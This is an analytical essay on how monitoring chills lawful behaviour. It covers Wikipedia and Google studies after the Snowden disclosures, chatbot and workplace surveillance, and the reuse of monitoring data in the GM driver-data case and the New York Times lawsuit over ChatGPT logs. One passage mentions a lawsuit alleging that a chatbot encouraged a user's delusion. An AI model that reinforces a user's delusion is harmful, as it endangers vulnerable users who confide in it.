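A trial can count fraud reports, but it has no similar record of the lawful users whom monitoring deters. If a novelist drops a scene about a poisoning because someone at the AI company might read it, the usage records contain no trace of that decision. To measure this chilling effect, researchers have to estimate what people would have done without monitoring.

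### What counts as a chilling effect

A chilling effect covers only lawful behaviour, so a fraudster who gives up because of monitoring counts as deterred. It also matters whether lawful users stopped an activity or moved it elsewhere. Someone who takes a question about HIV to another chatbot still gets an answer, but the first provider sees the same gap in its records as if the person had asked no one.

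Penney (2022) distinguishes three reasons people hold back: fear of legal harm, fear of privacy harm and the pull of social conformity. A student writing about bombs may worry about the police, a patient may worry about a leak, and someone with unusual opinions may not want a stranger to find them odd. A provider that publishes its rules for calling the police might reassure the student but would do little for the other two.

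Researchers can't rely on asking people whether monitoring has silenced them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, quoted in Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), wrote that taking people at their word would let anyone claim a chilling effect, but that firm evidence would often be impossible to provide.

### Reading Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The reports gave researchers a date on which many people suddenly learned that the government might be watching what they did online.

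Penney compared monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered topics from a US government list of terrorism keywords, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly on the unlikely side.

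The study used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month t = a + b × t + c × D + d × (months since the event)

*D* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The number *c* is the immediate jump or drop, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. The table gives the immediate change in June 2013 for different groups of articles.

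| Articles | Immediate change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −34% | Yes |
| The same without the article on Hamas | −24% | Yes |
| The 30 that raters found most sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

Penney excluded the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its views. Without it, monthly views rose by about 41,000 each month before June 2013 and fell by 26,000 each month afterwards.

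The size of the drop that surveillance might explain depends heavily on the comparison group. For the 30 most sensitive articles, it is 24 percentage points when compared with infrastructure articles, 11 when compared with all of Wikipedia, and 7 when compared with security articles. After Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the terrorism articles fell by 25 percent and the security articles by 7 percent, a gap of 18 points. Penney treats the lack of a significant drop in the comparison groups as support for a chilling effect. But a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another do not establish that the drops differ, because that requires a test of the difference itself.

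#### The government's objections

Penney's analysis became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Salzberg (2019) criticized the analysis on behalf of the US Justice Department in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*.

Salzberg's most damaging objection is that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. This could distort the model's estimate. Suppose an article gets 100 views every month except April 2013, when it gets 160. The spike tilts the first line upwards, so the model estimates a drop of about 11 percent in June, although nothing changed that month.

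Penney replied with tests in which a break in June fitted the data better than a break in neighbouring months. Salzberg answered that these tests only compared models with a single break, so they could not show whether news events or school holidays better explained the data. A Wikimedia representative had testified that readership tends to dip in the summer.

The data also left out readers on phones, as The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out. According to Salzberg, mobile views grew from about 12 percent of the total to 32 percent during the study. If total readership had stayed the same, this shift alone would have cut desktop views by 23 percent. Because the shift was gradual, it could explain much of the decline in the months after June, but not a sudden drop in June itself.

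Salzberg then extended the data to 2018, with a rough adjustment for mobile readers, and found no lasting decline. Views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier levels. Views also peaked around major terrorist attacks in those years, which weakens this evidence, because readers drawn by the news could have hidden a continuing reluctance among others.

The Wikipedia study is consistent with a short-lived chilling effect, but it does not establish how large the effect was or that it lasted.

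### Searching Google

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Marthews and Tucker, tracked weekly Google searches for 282 terms in the US and ten other countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to embarrass them or get them into trouble. After the Snowden disclosures that June, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 percent compared with other terms.

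Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for the same date in 2012, a check the Wikipedia study lacks, and found no significant change, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to explain the drop. Few people seem to have moved their searches elsewhere, since DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, still had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

People outside the US, but not Americans, also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend, such as those about embarrassing personal topics. This matters to AI providers because it suggests that some people avoid private topics even when they have no reason to fear the police.

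The size of the effect is uncertain. The Signpost reports that the search study found a 5 percent fall. Salzberg notes that an analysis with additional variables in a 2017 version of the study appears to show a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, so nobody can convert the fall into a number of abandoned searches.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 book chapter, Marthews and Tucker argue that such studies let policymakers move from asking whether a chilling effect exists to deciding what to do about it. The search data make some effect plausible, but policymakers still need to know its size and duration, because a drop that fades in a month calls for a different response from one that lasts for years.

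### Telling people they are being watched

Experiments avoid the problem of other news by randomly assigning who is told about the surveillance. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes one by the researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, in which 255 people saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State, about half of them after reading reminders that the NSA monitors citizens online. All of them then rated how willing they were to comment on the post, share it, like it or write their own.

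On average, the reminder of surveillance made no difference. Its effect depended on both whether people thought most Americans disagreed with them and whether they considered surveillance justified. Among those who supported or tolerated surveillance, people with minority views became less willing to speak, while people who agreed with the majority became more willing, suggesting that monitoring can inhibit even people who don't oppose it.

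But the result is fragile. A pattern that depends on three things at once is hard to establish with 255 people. After showing participants the reminder, Stoycheff also asked them whether surveillance was justified. The reminder may have changed their answers and so altered who ended up in each group. Nobody in the experiment posted anything, either.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran a longer experiment with a representative sample to study dataveillance, the automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces. Greater exposure made a given person less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things online. But people with more total exposure were not reliably less comfortable than people with less. People may get used to the exposure, or they may differ in how comfortable they are to begin with.

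These studies disagree about who is most affected. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney surveyed people about four hypothetical situations. Penney reported in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) that the effect was stronger on younger people in every situation, and also stronger on women. Festic and colleagues found that women and older people were less comfortable overall, but found no evidence that exposure affected any group more than others. Their experiment deserves more weight than people's predictions about themselves, although it measured comfort rather than behaviour.

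### What chatbot users know

No published study appears to measure whether lawful users avoid topics because a chatbot provider monitors them, and there appears to be no reliable survey of how many users know that staff may read flagged conversations. Evidence about Wikipedia and Google is only a rough guide. A search is a few words, while a chatbot conversation can include a user's name, history and state of mind, so users have more to lose if someone reads it. But they may also feel that they are talking to a machine in private.

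The Florida woman who, according to the sheriff, used Claude like a diary may not have expected anyone to read what she wrote. Monitoring can't chill people who don't know about it. A clear notice is fairer to users, and deterrence depends on it, but it may silence people who would otherwise have kept writing. Hiding the monitoring would only postpone this problem, since millions of people can learn about it at once from news of an arrest, which would probably alarm them more than a notice would.

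A survey of what users know about monitoring should ask about specific practices, such as whether software checks chats for dangerous content, whether an employee can read a flagged chat, and whether the company would call the police about suicidal thoughts. "Do you know that your chats are monitored?" is too vague, because a user may think it refers to advertising. Wrong answers to the question about the police would be particularly important.

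### People who might need help

Someone who has suicidal or violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling another person. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may tell nobody. OpenAI does not refer users to the police over suicide risk alone, but this keeps users willing to talk only if they know and believe it.

Violent thoughts are a harder case, because a provider can't honestly promise never to report them. Suppose 200,000 users a year confide violent thoughts that they have not decided to act on, and a notice about referrals makes 5 percent of them stop confiding. If the chatbot would have talked one in 1,000 of those 10,000 people out of seriously hurting someone, the notice leads to ten more serious acts of violence a year. Referrals would have to prevent more than ten to reduce violence overall.

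All these numbers are invented, and the one about talking people out of violence is the most doubtful. A chatbot might calm a user and suggest a crisis line, or it might encourage a delusion, as one of the lawsuits against OpenAI alleges. People who stop confiding in a chatbot might turn to a friend or a doctor, which could be better for them. The example does show that a chilling effect too small for most studies to detect could still cancel the benefit of referrals.

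The best argument for referring users to the police is that some threats are too specific for a provider to responsibly ignore. That justifies a narrow rule, which is also easier to explain to frightened users. A notice could say that the company does not call the police just because someone feels suicidal or has disturbing thoughts, but may call them if someone seems about to hurt another person. A provider should publish such a notice only if its reviewers follow it.

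### Workers who cannot decline

A chatbot user can close the app, but a trucker, soldier or police officer usually has to accept the monitoring or leave the job. Counting the people who stop using the system would therefore miss most of the effect. Researchers have to look for lawful things that workers stop doing while they stay in the job.

A trucker might skip a rest stop because the software flags a parked truck as idle, or avoid phoning a union representative from a cab with a microphone. A police officer might fine someone when a warning would have been lawful and more sensible, because a supervisor reviewing the video could question the leniency. A soldier might stop reporting near misses if a report leads someone to check the weapon's log. In each case the employer's figures could look better, with less idle time, more consistent enforcement and fewer reported mistakes.

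The trials of body cameras and in-cab cameras are little help in judging the effect on lawful users, because they mostly measured force, complaints and risky driving. The increase in assaults on officers who wore cameras may be relevant, if the officers' self-consciousness caused it. Monitoring might also weaken people's sense of responsibility. An employee who assumes the system would stop anything wrong could break more rules, especially those the system doesn't check.

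An employer could look for such effects by introducing monitoring at randomly chosen depots first and comparing lawful breaks, voluntary reports of mistakes, sick leave and resignations there with those at depots not yet monitored. Resignations are especially informative, since leaving is the only way many workers can refuse monitoring. Interviews would help explain the figures, but workers have little reason to be candid with an employer that monitors them, so a union or university should run the interviews and give the employer only group results.

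### How a provider could measure it

An AI provider can measure this effect much better than Penney could, because it can choose at random who sees a notice. It could start with lawful topics that people might not want a stranger to know about, such as debt, abortion, depression or an abusive partner. Independent raters should choose these topics, along with some ordinary ones, such as recipes and spreadsheets. A tool like Clio could then count how many users raise each topic without showing anyone their conversations.

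Suppose that, before the test, 1 percent of users raise one of the sensitive topics in a given month. Half of the users then see a notice explaining when staff may read a chat. The share falls to 0.93 percent among those who saw the notice and to 0.98 percent among those who did not, so the notice accounts for a fall of about 5 percent. If the share raising ordinary topics falls by just as much among users who saw the notice, the notice has probably made people use the chatbot less for everything rather than avoid sensitive subjects.

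The topics should be ones that hardly any misusers raise. If one in 1,000 people who ask about debt were planning fraud, and all of them stopped asking, the number of people asking would drop by only 0.1 percent. A drop of 5 percent would therefore consist almost entirely of lawful users. A drop in questions about explosives would be much harder to interpret, because some of the missing questions might have come from people the notice was meant to deter.

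By the formula used above for body cameras, detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.95 percent requires about 606,000 users in each group, which a large service could easily supply. Measuring the chilling effect of monitoring on common topics is therefore much easier than measuring whether monitoring prevents rare attacks.

The test would still have gaps. Users who never saw the notice may hear about the monitoring in the news, which would make the measured effect too small. People may mention a topic but leave out the important part, which a count of topics would not show. A provider can't see whether someone who stopped asking went to a competitor, a doctor or nobody, and would need a separate survey of volunteers to find out. The test should run for at least six months to show whether any fall fades as people forget the notice.

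The provider could test whether fear of being reported keeps users from mentioning suicidal thoughts by reassuring some of them. It should not randomly frighten people to see who stops talking. Everyone would get the same notice and the same access to help, and a random half would also see a plain sentence saying that the company does not call the police over suicidal thoughts alone. If more users in that half mentioned such thoughts or followed a link to a crisis line, fear had probably kept some people silent, and the provider could show the sentence to everyone.

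## Preventing the data from being put to other uses

A chatbot user may accept that software scans chats for threats and still hold back for fear that an insurer or an ex-partner's lawyer will read them. Monitoring data have been put to other uses in several ways, and a safeguard against one can fail to prevent the others.

### From the car to the insurer

General Motors (GM) offered drivers a feature called Smart Driver through OnStar, its connected-car service. In a complaint quoted by WSB-TV, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM told drivers the data would help them assess their own driving, then sold records of their driving and precise location without their consent. Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal* reports that data brokers bought the records and sold them to insurers, which raised drivers' rates.

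A record can lose its context when someone else receives it. A driver who sees a hard stop in a weekly report may remember the child who ran into the road, but an insurer reading the same report knows only that the car braked hard.

When the FTC announced the case in January 2025, it said the data came from millions of vehicles. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) reported the final order on 14 January 2026. According to the FTC, the order bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on people for businesses such as lenders and insurers. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must let US consumers request a copy of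 their data and ask for its deletion.

After five years, the protection against sale to these agencies will depend on consent. That is a weak point because the FTC accused GM of using a misleading process to sign people up. The order also binds only GM, and a deletion request to GM may not cover copies that brokers and insurers already hold.

### Chats in a copyright lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, so they asked for the conversations of its users, who had no part in the dispute.

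On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all chats it would otherwise delete, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered consumer accounts and most developer access, but not Enterprise customers, education customers or developers with zero data retention. OpenAI said it stored the chats separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

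OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep most of what it had already set aside and continue to preserve chats from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers named.

The publishers also wanted to read conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with private details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the relevant ones. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat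 logs in copyright litigation*. He found that the lower court had properly weighed users' privacy, given the limited number of chats, the removal of identifying details and a protective order. OpenAI says it has complied.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI randomly sampled the chats from the period December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise accounts. Early deletion and business contracts therefore protected some people, but not consumers who had left old chats in their accounts.

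In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe two existing collections of 78 million and 10 million chats, which also total 88 million. They say OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 for its own evaluations. If so, when a company copies chats for internal research, a court can demand those copies too.

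As of 2 November 2026, the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Requests from police and private litigants

Government agencies are asking OpenAI for users' conversations more often. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024, 75 in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data rose from 57 to 224 and then to 620 over the same periods. The number of users also grew, so these figures do not show how much an individual user's risk has changed.

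In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts to governments, while the publishers obtained 20 million conversations through one copyright lawsuit. But the effect on each person is very different, because the publishers received chats without names, whereas police usually want to know what a particular suspect wrote.

OpenAI (2026) says that it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. This policy protects users from informal police requests, but not from searches authorised by a judge. Chats can be powerful evidence in court. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 US cases in two years that used chatbot histories, and that experts think the histories reveal thoughts and intentions with unusual clarity.

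Deleting data after 30 days offers limited protection. Anthropic explains that a US agency can ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency obtains legal authority to see them. A request that arrives on day 29 therefore prevents the deletion. Anthropic's ordinary figures on government requests also leave out national security requests, which it reports separately, once a year and with a year's delay.

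Private litigants can request user data too, for example in a business dispute. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything in a civil case, where this is legally possible and appropriate. Notice matters because the user may be the only person with a reason to object.

### Staff, model training and thieves

Employees can also put data to other uses without it leaving the company. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared clips from customers' car cameras with one another. Some employees need to watch clips to do their jobs, so a company can't block all access, but it can record who opens each clip and for which task. A supervisor can then ask why someone opened 300 clips while working on 20 cases. The log would not show that an employee had photographed the screen.

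*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies still commonly trained models on consumers' data by default. It examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the viewpoint of an EU consumer. Two people read each service's terms separately, and the researchers then resolved any differences. OpenAI, for instance, trains on consumers' data unless they turn this off in their settings, but does not train on business customers' data by default.

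Turning training off later may not undo its effects, because a company can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from a chat, even if it deletes the stored copy.

Pandit and colleagues also found that providers reserve the right to use what people type for many purposes. These could include advertising, and users have reason to check for it separately because a promise not to sell conversations does not rule it out. If someone asks about debt, a provider could show them a lender's advertisement without giving the lender the chat.

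Such terms do not stop thieves. In October 2026 a security startup entered Anthropic's business systems and reached some customers' account details, but no conversations. A criminal with even a list of customers could send those customers convincing emails about their accounts. Stolen conversations would be far worse, because a criminal could use them for blackmail.

### What each safeguard stops

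None of the common safeguards works against every route except leaving no data to take.

| Safeguard | What it stops or limits | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device, with immediate deletion | Every route, as long as it works as described | A software update that starts sending data out |
| Short retention | The amount that courts, police and thieves can get | Anything someone copies or freezes before deletion |
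| Separate storage | A thief or employee who gets into one system and tries to reach another | A sale or a court order, because the company controls both systems |
| Logged staff access | Browsing by employees who fear discovery | Staff with a plausible reason to look, and everyone if nobody reads the log |
| Contract terms | The company's own reuse, such as training | Thieves, and most legal demands |
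| Legal bars on reuse | Sale, and other uses that managers would have approved | Thieves, companies that expect no enforcement, and uses the law exempts |

Contract terms protect large customers better than they protect individuals. A hospital can negotiate zero data retention and sue if the provider breaks the agreement. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services they examined could change their consumer terms at any time, giving users 30 days to accept the changes or leave.

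A promise not to store data protects users more than a promise not to use stored data for other purposes, because stored data remain available to anyone who can override the promise, such as a court, or break in. During the copyright case, the preservation order did not affect OpenAI's customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

Removing names from chats protects users less than deleting the chats. If a chat mentions "the only vet on the island" and a fire in her barn last March, software can remove her name and phone number, but anyone who lives on the island will still know who she is.

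### The privacy rules for the EU distraction warning

The distraction warning in new EU cars processes data on the device, and the law bars reuse of that data. The European Commission's rule forbids the system to rely on biometric data, defined as the result of processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The system may still film the driver's face to find the eyes and calculate that the driver is looking, for example, 35 degrees down, but it may not work out who the driver is.

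The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and it must operate within a closed loop. The parent law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), also requires the system to delete the data immediately and bans third-party access to it.

These clauses would prohibit a sale like GM's, but they set no limit in minutes or days on how long a car may keep data. What data the system needs depends partly on what the manufacturer builds. The Commission's rule lets a car adapt its warnings to previous events and to the driver's behaviour, and a car that warns earlier after three long glances has to keep a record of them. The duty to delete immediately makes it hard to justify months of storage, but a manufacturer could plausibly claim to need the last half hour.

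The regulation's own list of definitions includes neither "closed-loop system" nor "third parties". A broker is clearly a third party, but a carmaker might argue that it is not one in a car it made. A closed loop should keep the data from the carmaker too, but the regulation weakens this argument by using the term loosely and applying it to the crash recorder as well.

#### How an owner could check

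In Service-Public's *New cars* (2026), the French government says that the technology stores no personal or biometric data, but the EU rules allow the system to keep the data it needs. CTIF's *Vision for zero deaths in European traffic* (2026) reports that some critics worry that manufacturers outside the EU, including those in China, could access data from inside the car.

An owner could check what data the carmaker holds about them by requesting a copy of their personal data, which EU data protection law entitles anyone to do. If the carmaker sends camera images or a list of distraction warnings, the owner has found a problem. If the company sends nothing, it may have no such data, or it may have data that it does not consider personal.

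A technically skilled owner could measure how much data the car transmits, though encryption would normally prevent the owner from reading it. Video at one megabit per second adds up to about 450 megabytes an hour, which should stand out. But a record of gaze direction might need only two four-byte numbers 30 times a second, or less than one megabyte an hour, which ordinary traffic such as map updates could easily hide.

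Vehicle inspections could help with part of this. Inspectors must be able to check the integrity of the warning system's software through an electronic connection, where the car's design allows it and the data are available. This check can reveal unauthorised changes, but not whether the approved software itself sends data to the manufacturer.

The most convincing check would be for an independent laboratory to examine the software, record all the data a test car transmits, and repeat the work after major updates. Few owners could arrange this, but a consumer organisation or a regulator could do it for each car model and publish the results.

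#### Other cameras in the same car

The ban on identification applies to the distraction warning system, not to the camera. The Commission's rule explicitly allows the system to use cameras already in the car, so one camera could send its images to two programs. The distraction warning must not recognise the driver, but another program could do so to adjust the seat. That program would still be subject to general data protection law, but not to the stricter clauses on the distraction warning.

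There is a less obvious gap during partial automation, when the automation's own driver monitoring may replace the distraction warning. The same camera might keep monitoring the driver's eyes for a system that these clauses do not cover, which could last for most of a long motorway trip.

A buyer should therefore ask which programs receive images from each cabin camera, which of them can save or transmit anything, and whether turning off one feature also stops the others.

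### Privacy or evidence

Processing data on the device and then deleting it protects privacy best, but it also destroys the record that investigators need. If GM's cars had handled driving data this way, no broker could have bought it. But crash investigators would have found no data either, and drivers would have had less reason to fear being caught.

OpenAI promises users that it will remove deleted chats within 30 days, but the publishers in the copyright case say that it should have suspended routine deletion when the Times sued, and that it went on deleting chats even after the court's order of May 2025. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company. They say that more than a million of the 20 million chats selected for the sample had disappeared before OpenAI produced the sample, and that OpenAI replaced them with others.

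These are one side's allegations. But even a company acting in good faith would face this conflict, because it can't both delete a chat at a user's request and preserve it for a court. Users need to know that a promise of deletion has exceptions, and OpenAI's policy mentions legal and security reasons for keeping data longer.

Removing details creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI first produced the sample with over 19 billion redactions. The judge, who called the data "unusable", mentioned 15.4 million logs, which would mean about 1,200 redactions in each. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026, but the publishers complain that it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles. Restoring details made the chats more useful as evidence but increased the risk that a reader could recognise someone.

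How much data should be kept depends on what the monitoring is for. A distraction warning needs no record, while a provider that bans users or reports them to the police needs the conversations behind those decisions. It has a much weaker reason to keep ordinary chats for years in case they become useful.

An operator that needs to keep a record can make it harder to open. Suppose a haulage firm's cabin cameras overwrite their recordings every hour. After a crash, the camera saves the last minute and encrypts it with a key in two parts, one for the firm and one for the drivers' union. Neither can watch the video alone, so a manager could not browse it, and a thief would have to break into both offices. The video is kept for use in court, and a court could still order both sides to hand over their parts.

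This arrangement works for sudden events such as crashes, but not for the slow campaigns that AI providers look for. Some of the conflict will remain with those campaigns, and a provider that chooses to keep data for less time has to accept missing more of them.

### EU and US law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to specify why it collects personal data. The company may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose, unless the person consents or a law allows it. It must also delete data it no longer needs. Some products, such as the distraction warning and eCall, have narrower rules. Personal data from eCall, the automatic emergency call from a crashed car, may be used only to handle the emergency.

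The US has no general federal law of this kind. Some states have privacy laws, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by individual companies. The GM order gives drivers rights that resemble European ones, but only against one carmaker and only after the data had reached insurers. It became final about two years after the New York Times exposed the sales. In the EU, similar duties would have applied to every carmaker from the start, although authorities there also often act only after someone has exposed a violation.

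US courts may also give less weight to the privacy of chatbot conversations. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Judge Stein considered the privacy interest of ChatGPT users weaker than that of people who are wiretapped, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. On this reasoning, routinely keeping data makes the data harder to protect later.

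Under the agreement that ended the preservation order, OpenAI no longer had to keep the chats it had set aside if the requests came from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. The agreement does not explain why it treats these requests differently, but European data protection law is the likely reason. The exemption depends on where the request came from, so it would not cover chats a Parisian had with ChatGPT while on holiday in New York. OpenAI must still preserve chats from accounts linked to the publishers' list of domains, wherever the requests came from.

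At first, European law did not keep these chats out of the US case, because the order of May 2025 made no exception for them. It also has not ended training by default, which Pandit and colleagues found in terms that apply to EU consumers. A company can write a broad purpose into its terms before it collects any data, so it need not change the purpose later. How much the GDPR protects users therefore depends on whether regulators and courts accept such broad purposes.
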